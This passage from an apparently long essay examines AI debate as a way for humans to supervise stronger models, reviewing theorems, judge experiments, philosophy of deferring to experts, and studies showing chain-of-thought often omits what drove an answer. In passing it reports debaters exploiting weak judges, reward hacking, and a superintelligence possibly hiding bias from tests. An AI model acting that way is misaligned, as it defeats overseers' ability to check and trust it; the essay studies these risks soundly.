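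Alice would probably get away with lying in any one debate, then. If she lies in 300 debates about the same claim, her chance of losing at least once is about 99%, and the judge has to decide only 300 small claims instead of 970,299. If she is honest and her case is sturdy enough, she wins every time. Unlike in the earlier protocol, on every question each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does.

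Li and colleagues also prove that nobody can do much better. Suppose every split in the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the argument is d levels deep and all the claims at the bottom are different. A judge who wants to be right with probability 1 − ε then needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d answers. With ρ = 4, three levels and 90% reliability, that is at least 52 answers. A judge who asks for fewer must leave almost unexamined some group of claims large enough to change the verdict, and Alice's mistakes could be in that group. This holds even if Bob is honest and the judge can see the whole structure of the argument. The judge who read only 23 digits could do so because Bob could always find the false step.

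The lower bound assumes that people can learn what a human judge thinks of a claim only by asking the judge. If they could write human judgement as a formula, interactive proof methods might help them do much better, but Li and colleagues think this implausible.

Proofs do badly under these rules because every step has to be right. A debate that allows a sensitivity of 4 would reject any single-level proof with more than four steps. This does little harm in mathematics, where a proof assistant can check every step. The claim about the drug suits the protocol much better, since several trials can support it and it may still hold if one of them is faulty. But both sides must first agree on how the larger claim depends on the smaller ones.

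### When the judge gets the last claim wrong

All of these theorems treat the human judge's answer about the last small claim as the truth and concern whether the debate reaches the conclusion that follows from his answers. A perfect debate therefore gives the judge the answer he would have reached by deciding all 970,299 small claims himself, and it may reproduce any blind spot he has.

Even rare mistakes by the judge can spoil the result. If the judge gets 1% of small claims wrong at random, an honest Alice has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 debates without a loss. The judge could allow for this by counting her losses. If Bob chose at random, an honest Alice would lose about three of the 300 debates on average, and a lying one at least seven or eight. But mistakes from a shared blind spot aren't random, and a dishonest Bob could steer every debate towards such a mistake.

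In the parent's case, the debaters might quickly agree about the lake, the children and the numbers, and disagree only about whether it matters morally whose child someone is. That question is short enough to put to a judge, but it is hardly easier than the one he started with. He would know exactly which claim his verdict depended on, but he would still have to decide it by the intuition that the superintelligence says is mistaken.

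### Human judges

The most encouraging experiment with human judges is the 2024 one by Akbir Khan and others, whose consultancy results appeared in the previous section. The judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, while two AI debaters who could read it quoted passages to support their answers. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. As supporters of debate had hoped, the judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, whereas more persuasive consultants had made them less accurate.

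Part of the benefit probably came from the quotations, which gave the judges information they didn't have. According to the review of earlier work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Debate may therefore help us less if a superintelligence's argument about the medicine or the parent depends on evidence we have already seen.

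Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied people who already had opinions. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, and arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false general belief about their subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each participant chose between two statements on the subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

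Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it; guessing would give 50%. When people instead questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The study collected 507 human judgements across five versions of the experiment. Judging by the percentages, only 92 people took part in the plain debate version, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after.

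The improvement is too large to attribute to chance, even after correcting for the number of comparisons. But 53 right answers out of 92 is not reliably better than tossing a coin. The difference of about nine points between the final scores for debate and the single AI could also be due to chance. These debates undid much of the harm from false beliefs, but they did not make people good judges of the subject.

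Combining the judgements of small groups and giving confident judges more weight raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. If each judge were right 57.6% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of 101 judges would be right about 94% of the time. In practice, accuracy would fall well short of that on any question where most people share a misconception.

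Judges who were more confident after the debate were more often right. Across the debate and discussion groups, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judges were that confident.

An earlier experiment used claims about COVID-19 and gave clearer results. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics as judges. The debaters, both GPT-4o, could cite scientific sources, and the judges could question them. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 sessions with a single AI that argued for a randomly chosen side.

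Much of the difference came from judges who started out right. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions with a single AI and 8.6% of debates. An opposing AI seems to help most by keeping people from being talked out of the truth. The sceptics improved with either method, and the difference between the two was small enough to be due to chance.

### Style and speaking order

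A judge who hears both sides can still be swayed by the style of an argument. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about a detective story and decided who the culprit was. Both debaters had the same evidence. In most of the debates, one debater used a style intended to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, such as the tendency to trust technical language. The style shifted verdicts towards that debater by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether the debater was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

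The plausible range is wide, from 2.9 to 14.2 points, and the study was too small to confirm an effect for any one style. The researchers also kept only debates that moved at least one AI judge, so the average effect of style is probably smaller elsewhere. Still, 8.6 points is slightly more than the margin by which Carro and colleagues' judges beat guessing after a debate. If both debaters learned the same tricks, the effects might cancel out, but the honest one might not learn them as well.

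Only 30% of people correctly noticed which side was using such a style, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Those judges may simply have been better at the task, so this doesn't show that telling judges to look at physical evidence would help.

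The order of speaking appeared to make an even larger difference. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the gap could exist just because two of the mysteries were easier than the other two. Overall, the judges did little better than chance at choosing between two suspects.

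### AI judges

If people are such uncertain judges, AI models that are weaker than the debaters but don't tire as people do might replace them. Carro and colleagues tested this and found mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which may be chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. When the researchers instructed judges to start from a true or a false general belief, only two of the five larger models improved significantly.

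Panels of AI judges didn't reliably help either. In panels of three copies of the same model, judges who were alone in having the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while judges who were alone in having the wrong answer adopted the right one only 18% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges were more likely to switch when they were wrong than when they were right, though with three judges that difference could be chance. Seven copies of one model were no more accurate than three, presumably because they shared blind spots.

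Rahman and colleagues were much more hopeful about AI judges. For each AI judge, they gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of one of their human participants and asked it to judge as that person. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Rahman and colleagues compared the final accuracy of AI judges with that of people, while Carro and colleagues asked how much AI judges improved. When not assigned a belief, most of Carro and colleagues' AI judges also ended up far more accurate than the human judges. They started near 85% or 90% accuracy, probably because the facts were in their training data, so a debate had little room to improve their answers.

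The personas also differed. Carro and colleagues instructed some judges to hold a false belief about the subject under debate, and most of those judges kept it. The COVID-19 sceptic persona gave judges only a general outlook, which leaves more room to accept a particular claim about masks. The COVID-19 debaters could also cite sources, which may have given the judges facts they lacked. In that study, the judges with personas were the same model as the debaters, so their success doesn't show that a weak judge can supervise a stronger debater. Neither these differences nor the studies themselves explain why a persona should make GPT-4o nearly nine points more accurate than it is without one.

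Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at when a weak AI judge benefits from hearing a second model. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles so that a program could check every answer. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an assigned position, unlike in the other experiments. Hearing the critic as well as the proposer raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

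In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the judge often just summarised them. One of these two judges, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, did its own checking in at least 67% of its correct verdicts when there was only a proposer, but in at most 31% when there was also a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the theory, because an opponent's objection is of little use to a judge who treats it as one more opinion.

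Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, so the later rounds added little. This doesn't refute the idea of narrowing a dispute step by step, because on these problems a single counterexample can show that a program is wrong, and one good objection was enough.

These experiments used debate to judge answers, but debate's inventors wanted to use it to train AI systems. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zachary Kenton and others, who found that training with debate led to less reward hacking, or earning high marks without doing what the task was meant to require, than ordinary training on an AI's feedback. In another 2026 study they cite, training with a weaker judge made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Debaters could do the same unnoticed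 on problems whose answers researchers can't check.

### How far above the judge the debaters were

None of these experiments tests debaters as far above the judge as a superintelligence would be above us. The participants in Carro and colleagues' study could have looked up the answers in an afternoon, and any careful reader had the evidence to solve the detective stories. One of the widest measured gaps is in the logic puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% by itself and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. Debate raised that judge's score by 14 points. This is encouraging, but the judge could test the critic's objection against the puzzle, much as anyone could have checked Cole's multiplication.

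There is some evidence that judging becomes harder as the gap in ability between the judge and the debaters widens. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and others, who modelled supervision as a set of four games. The weaker supervisor succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games it succeeded less often as the system it supervised grew stronger. A 2024 study by Kenton and others found that debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters.

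Two superintelligences might also fail to correct each other. In most of these experiments, the debaters were copies of one model. If a superintelligence has a blind spot, a copy assigned to oppose it would probably share it, and might attack every step in the argument except the wrong one. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that Bob follows the protocol and that the judge is right at the end. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Bob doesn't have to see the mistake, because he chooses at random. But Alice decides how to split up the argument, and the judge would still have to recognise a false claim that neither superintelligence had noticed.

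An experiment with a larger gap needs questions that people can't answer but whose answers researchers can check. In mathematics, for example, two very strong models could argue about whether a new conjecture is true before judges who haven't seen the formal proof. Researchers could then use Lean to check how often the judges were right. They would learn something about obfuscated arguments and the patience of human judges, but much less about the lake, because no one could check the judges' answers there.

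## How far to believe reasoning that cannot be checked

If no proof, trial or debate can show whether a superintelligence is right about the parent at the lake, we can still ask how far to take its word. Deferring to it wouldn't settle the dispute by argument, but people defer to experts about most things, and philosophers have worked out in some detail when this is reasonable.

### Experts whose reasons we cannot assess

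In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) starts from things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could look into either of these, but life is too short to look into everything he believes this way. He also struggled with first-year calculus and suspects that he could never follow the evidence for relativity. He still thinks these beliefs are rational, because he has good reasons to believe that other people have good reasons for them. Otherwise, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more.

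Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then searched more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues got a given number in the paper.

Hardwig concludes that a layperson may raise objections but must let the expert judge them, even if the layperson still finds them convincing. He makes exceptions for experts who lie, have a stake in the answer or cover for their colleagues. He adds that these faults matter less among experts, who can test one another's arguments and will discover such faults.

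This reasoning is less convincing when a superintelligence dismisses our objections, even though it too is better placed than we are. We trust the 99 physicists partly because other physicists could have caught a mistake in any part of their work. A superintelligence may have no human colleagues who can do this, so if it is biased or dishonest about the lake, perhaps nobody will find out.

### Five grounds for trusting an expert

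A novice who hears two experts disagree can try to assess the issue or try to assess the experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls the first approach "extremely unpromising" because the experts' training gives them such an advantage. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) takes the second approach and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. Here the two experts are the human specialists who defend a position and the superintelligence that rejects it.

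A novice can't assess most of the premises in an expert's argument, but he can see whether other experts have answered it. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows more. Goldman thinks that quick and smooth answers may also be a sign of expertise, though a poor one, because skilled debaters can give them without being experts. A superintelligence would presumably answer every point quickly and smoothly whether or not it was right, so winning the exchange would only confirm that it is more capable than its opponents.

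Agreement is worth less than it seems if the experts copy one another. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that they are intellectually "merely his clones". He shows by Bayes' theorem that a follower's agreement is extra evidence only if the follower is more likely to agree with the guru when the guru is right than when he is wrong. Copies of one AI model are clones almost literally. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and both give the same answer to a new one:

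| Second model | Both right | Both wrong | Chance that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy that always agrees | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| A model that makes half of the first one's mistakes | 85% | 5% | 94% |
| A model whose mistakes are independent | 81% | 1% | 99% |

Copies of the same model sometimes disagree, because a model's output is partly random. If a thousand runs give the same answer, it is very unlikely to be a random slip, but it could still be a mistake the model learned in training. Models from different companies differ more, but they are trained on much the same writing, so they may share some mistakes.

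Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general. It may fail when people choose whom to follow, as they often do. If ten careful people have each picked the same guru after looking at several, their choice is some evidence that he is reliable. Copies of a model provide no such evidence, because they never chose the original.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because a university certifies people who have mastered what its examiners believe. No human examiner could certify a superintelligence's moral reasoning in this way. Another AI might be able to, but we would need a reason to trust it. If it had the same training as the superintelligence, its approval would be little better evidence than the approval of a copy of the superintelligence.

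Interests and biases are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI developers also have products to sell, and a superintelligence might have aims of its own or have learned to please its users. We could test it for bias more thoroughly than we can test a human expert, by asking fresh copies the same question thousands of times and varying who appears to benefit from the answer. If the answer changes with the beneficiary, we have found a bias. But a superintelligence might recognise the test and hide its bias. The test would also miss any bias that doesn't depend on who benefits, such as one that every AI has learned from human writing.

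Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. In 2000, only people with special knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone keeps getting such questions right, novices can infer that the person has some special way of knowing, even without understanding it. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands.

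This ground applies equally to a superintelligence and a human, as long as the questions can be checked. Moral questions are different. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath's point that we have no independent check for moral expertise, so we can't easily identify the people who have it.

### Replacing our reasons or adding to them

Suppose we believe, based on its track record, that a superintelligence is more reliable than we are about some subject. We could then adopt its beliefs and set our own reasons aside, or we could treat its beliefs as one more piece of evidence.

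The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief in a claim p is a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p" (from her 2012 book, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*). If the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe the opposite. Lackey explains that my own reasons don't disappear, but I stop weighing them, much as a driver in a hurry stops at a red light without weighing the delay against the fine. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) says she wanted to show that people who value autonomy can still rationally accept traditional authorities, including the Catholic Church.

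Zagzebski's main argument comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. If an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do, and I sometimes overrule it without further information, I will make mistakes at my own higher rate in those cases. She adds an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time.

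Zagzebski allows me to accept an authority if I conscientiously judge that its beliefs will survive my own reflection better than beliefs I work out for myself. Lackey objects that someone who grew up among white supremacists reflects using that group's beliefs, so its teachings will survive that reflection. She also objects to letting an authority's word replace one's own reasons. If a pastor she regarded as a moral authority told her that women are morally inferior to men, that view would require her to believe him despite all her evidence to the contrary.

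A defender of Zagzebski could answer that outrageous advice is a reason to stop treating the adviser as an authority. A patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills a day should find another doctor. But to recognise that the advice is outrageous, the patient has to use some of the reasons that the doctor's word was supposed to replace. And if we have all been badly wrong about something, a superintelligence's most valuable advice might also look outrageous at first.

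Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers. In *To preempt or not to preempt*, she argued that we should neither always replace our reasons with an authority's nor always add the two together. An example shows where the two policies differ. Suppose a superintelligence answers 95% of the yes-or-no questions on some subject correctly, and its mistakes are independent of ours. We are right 70% of the time on most questions, but 99% of the time on the few where we feel certain.

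| Situation | Chance that the AI is right, if its belief replaces our reasons | Chance that the AI is right, if we weigh both |
|---|---|---|
| It agrees with our ordinary opinion | 95% | 98% |
| It contradicts our ordinary opinion | 95% | 89% |
| It contradicts us when we feel certain | 95% | 16% |

When the AI agrees with us, weighing its judgment together with our own reasons makes us more confident than letting its judgment replace them. This fits Christoph Jäger's objection in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) that Zagzebski's view goes wrong especially when a person and an authority already agree. A doctor with good grounds for a diagnosis has no reason to discard them because an AI has reached the same diagnosis.

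The two policies differ only when the AI contradicts us and we feel certain. Weighing is then much better, but only because we assumed that we are right 99% of the time when we feel certain. If we instead use the 45% error rate that Jones and colleagues found among people who were at least 90% sure, the 16% in the last row becomes 94%, and we should follow the AI under both policies. So Raz's argument is sound for people who can't tell which of their own opinions are reliable, which may be most of us in many subjects.

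Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the weighing view to AI. Lange worries that users will assume an accurate AI has already taken their own reasons into account. His rule is to defer to an AI that has proved reliable, unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that it is biased or keeps making errors.
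- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees with it.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

When none of the conditions holds, the user defers, so in ordinary cases Lange's advice is close to Zagzebski's. The last condition would seldom hold with a superintelligence that has read nearly everything, although a patient might know of a symptom that nobody has written down. In the dispute about the medicine, a superintelligence might well meet Lange's standard if its earlier claims about drugs had held up in trials. In the parent's case, we should not defer, because the question lies outside any field in which the superintelligence could have proved reliable.

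### What an unexplained objection is worth

Suppose a superintelligence objects, for reasons we can't follow, to a position that fifty examiners have failed to fault, and we weigh its opinion against that long scrutiny. According to the formula for failed searches, the odds that the position was flawed might have been 0.055 before the objection, or about a 5% chance.

How much this should worry us depends on how often the superintelligence objects to flawed positions and how often it objects to sound ones. Suppose it objects to 95% of flawed positions and 2% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 such positions, about 52 are flawed and 948 are sound. The superintelligence objects to about 49 of the flawed ones and 19 of the sound ones, so about 72% of its objections are correct.

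The next table varies the assumptions. None of the rates in it is a measurement.

| Odds of a flaw beforehand | Objects to flawed positions | Objects to sound positions | Chance of a flaw after it objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 95% | 2% | 72% |
| 0.055 | 95% | 10% | 34% |
| 0.0052 (no shared blind spot) | 95% | 2% | 20% |

If the superintelligence objects to 10% of sound positions instead of 2%, the position is still more likely to be sound than flawed. The same is true if human examiners have no shared blind spot, because their fifty failed searches are then much stronger evidence that the position is sound. So two people who agree about how reliable the superintelligence is can reasonably disagree about its objection if only one of them thinks humans tend to miss the same flaws.

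The false-alarm rate is the easiest to estimate. Researchers could show the superintelligence arguments known to be sound that it hasn't seen before, and count how many it rejects. They could use unpublished written proofs that people have carefully compared with versions accepted by Lean, or, in medicine, unpublished findings that large trials have confirmed.

Researchers could plant errors in sound arguments and count how often the superintelligence catches them, but this would measure only its detection of ordinary flaws. In the example, about nine tenths of the remaining chance of a flaw comes from the shared blind spot. If the superintelligence objects to 95% of positions with ordinary flaws but only 30% of those with blind-spot flaws, the chance of a flaw after it objects is about 50% rather than 72%.

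A better test would be to train an AI only on writing from before people discovered a famous mistake, and see whether it objects to the mistaken belief. This would be expensive, and there may be too few well-documented mistakes to measure precisely how often such AIs object.

The starting odds depend on how often similar positions have turned out to be wrong, and on how many flaws lie in the shared blind spot. AI might eventually help estimate the number of those flaws too. If AI models keep finding flaws in a field that careful human re-examination missed, and people can confirm them once they know where to look, the blind spot in that field is probably large.

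We would also need to know how many times people had asked the question and whether they had reported every answer. Suppose somebody asks the superintelligence ten times, gets one objection and reports only that. If false alarms occur independently in 2% of runs, ten runs on a sound position have an 18% chance of producing at least one. The 72% chance of a flaw then falls to about 23%, even if ten runs are certain to produce an objection to a flawed position. A second superintelligence that objected independently, with the same error rates as the first, would raise the 72% to over 99%. If the first superintelligence examined the position and did not object, the chance of a flaw would fall from 5% to about 0.3%.

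### From checkable questions to the others

Nobody can measure how often a superintelligence objects to moral positions that are sound, because there is no agreed list of them. Its record on checkable questions might still be some reason to trust it on moral ones, but how strong a reason depends on whether skill at answering checkable questions carries over to moral ones.

Suppose we are 90% sure that the parent may save their own child, but a superintelligence with a perfect record on checkable questions says that the parent must save the other two. We think there is a 50% chance that its skill carries over to morality, making it always right there too, and that otherwise its moral answers are no better than a coin toss. We should then expect it to answer 75% of moral questions correctly, and its verdict should raise our belief that the parent must save the other two from 10% to 25%. Further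 successes in mathematics would raise that belief more only if they made it more likely that the skill carries over, and Wei Dai's doubts about philosophy give us some reason to question whether they would.

The researcher Carl Shulman has a plan for choosing which AI to trust on questions whose answers nobody can check. Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan and considers it arguably the most promising. Developers would build several superintelligences that form beliefs by different methods. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple general principles. Researchers would see which did best at mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask it the questions they can't check.

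This is the track-record approach applied to methods of reasoning, and it would probably eliminate some bad ones. An AI that ignored counterexamples or never changed its mind would do badly at forecasting, and we shouldn't trust it on ethics either. But as Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges, the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about uncheckable ones. Suppose the AI that prefers simple principles wins because simple theories predict the weather and the movements of planets well. It then says the parent must save the other two, because "save more people" is a simpler rule than one with exceptions for family. The contest didn't test whether simpler moral rules are more likely to be true.

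Two superintelligences might do equally well on every checkable question and still disagree about the lake, because one started with the intuition that parents have special duties and the other did not. The contest would give us no basis for choosing between them. Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining the views of several of the best AIs, which would help if their mistakes differed, but not if they all shared a mistaken intuition.

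Researchers could partly test the plan by choosing the best methods from their results in mathematics and physics alone, then checking whether they also did best in a very different field, such as predicting the outcomes of court cases. If success often carried over between distant fields, we would have more reason to expect it to carry over to ethics. Researchers could also follow Goldman's eclipse example and have the AIs answer questions that nobody can check yet but later events will decide, though neither test would include a question like the parent's.

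Bentham's Bulldog also describes a plan in which each generation of AIs grades the next. Human philosophers would grade the first AIs on how well they reason, not on whether the philosophers like their conclusions, and developers would use the grades to improve them. The plan depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. They can to some extent, since many philosophers can see that Derek Parfit's work is very good but couldn't have produced it.

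However, a Kantian and a utilitarian might both reason very well and reach opposite conclusions, and a grader who judged only their reasoning would promote both. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that this could happen but thinks that enough philosophical skill might reveal which theory is true, as some skill in biology reveals that evolution is true. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because biologists had fossils and the distribution of species to correct them.

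The ability to recognise better work may also fail above some level, and grading mistakes could accumulate. If each generation has a 5% chance of promoting a way of reasoning that is more impressive but less accurate, and later generations never correct it, the chance that twenty generations will all avoid this mistake is only 36%. The first mistake could come from the philosophers' own grades.

Bentham's Bulldog proposes building several ladders and trusting the conclusions on which they converge. Convergence would be meaningful evidence if the ladders began with graders from different traditions, because ladders that all began with the same philosophers might provide little more support by agreeing than Goldman's guru and the followers who believe whatever he says.

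Researchers could first try the ladder in mathematics by letting each generation of AIs grade the next one's written proofs without Lean. After ten generations, they would use Lean to check whether the highest grades still went to correct proofs. If not, it would be hard to justify using the ladder in ethics. Shulman's plan seems better because real-world results correct the AIs at least until the last step, whereas on the ladder the only correction may come from the graders.

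### Whether the displayed reasoning produced the answer

Reading a superintelligence's reasoning may not show us how it reached its conclusion. Many current AI models generate a "chain of thought", text that looks like step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the practical purpose of this text is to let the model do more computation, which makes its answers more accurate. The text can do this without accurately describing what caused the answer. Users often don't see all of it, because companies may hide it, have a smaller model summarise it or show only labels such as "analysing".

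Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so an accurate account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models have since replaced both and may do better or worse.

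People's explanations can be just as inaccurate. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When the researchers asked why, none mentioned its position.

The reasoning a superintelligence displays may not be what produced its answer, and how much this matters depends on what we want the reasoning for. If Lean accepts its proof, the proof is valid however the superintelligence found the theorem. But when we can't check an argument, we often read it for signs of whether its author is careful and honest, as Goldman's novice does when he watches two experts argue. Reasoning that did not produce the answer is poor evidence of care or honesty. For example, a superintelligence might decide that the parent must save the other two because its training rewarded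 that kind of answer, and then display a thoughtful discussion of duty and impartiality.

Seeing an AI's reasoning may also make people too trusting. Lack and colleagues review several experiments by other researchers. In one, adding an apparent explanation seemed to increase trust even when its content was random. Other research, on medical advice, suggests that people are more likely to follow a wrong recommendation when it comes with a specific explanation. In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations made lay people more inclined to accept the AI's advice uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its mistakes.

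Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should discourage people from asking models to give reasons for their answers. This goes too far for questions where a reader can check the reasoning, since the reader may find a false step and reject the answer. It is more reasonable where the reader can't check the steps, because they may make the reader more confident without providing any evidence. Lack and colleagues also point out that an accurate account of how an AI reached a wrong answer won't necessarily lead anyone to reject the answer.

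In another study they describe, some participants saw an AI explanation that contradicted established medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". This conclusion is often wrong about today's models, but it would often be right about a superintelligence. A reader who found a strange step in the superintelligence's argument about the lake would have no good way to tell whether it was an error or an insight.
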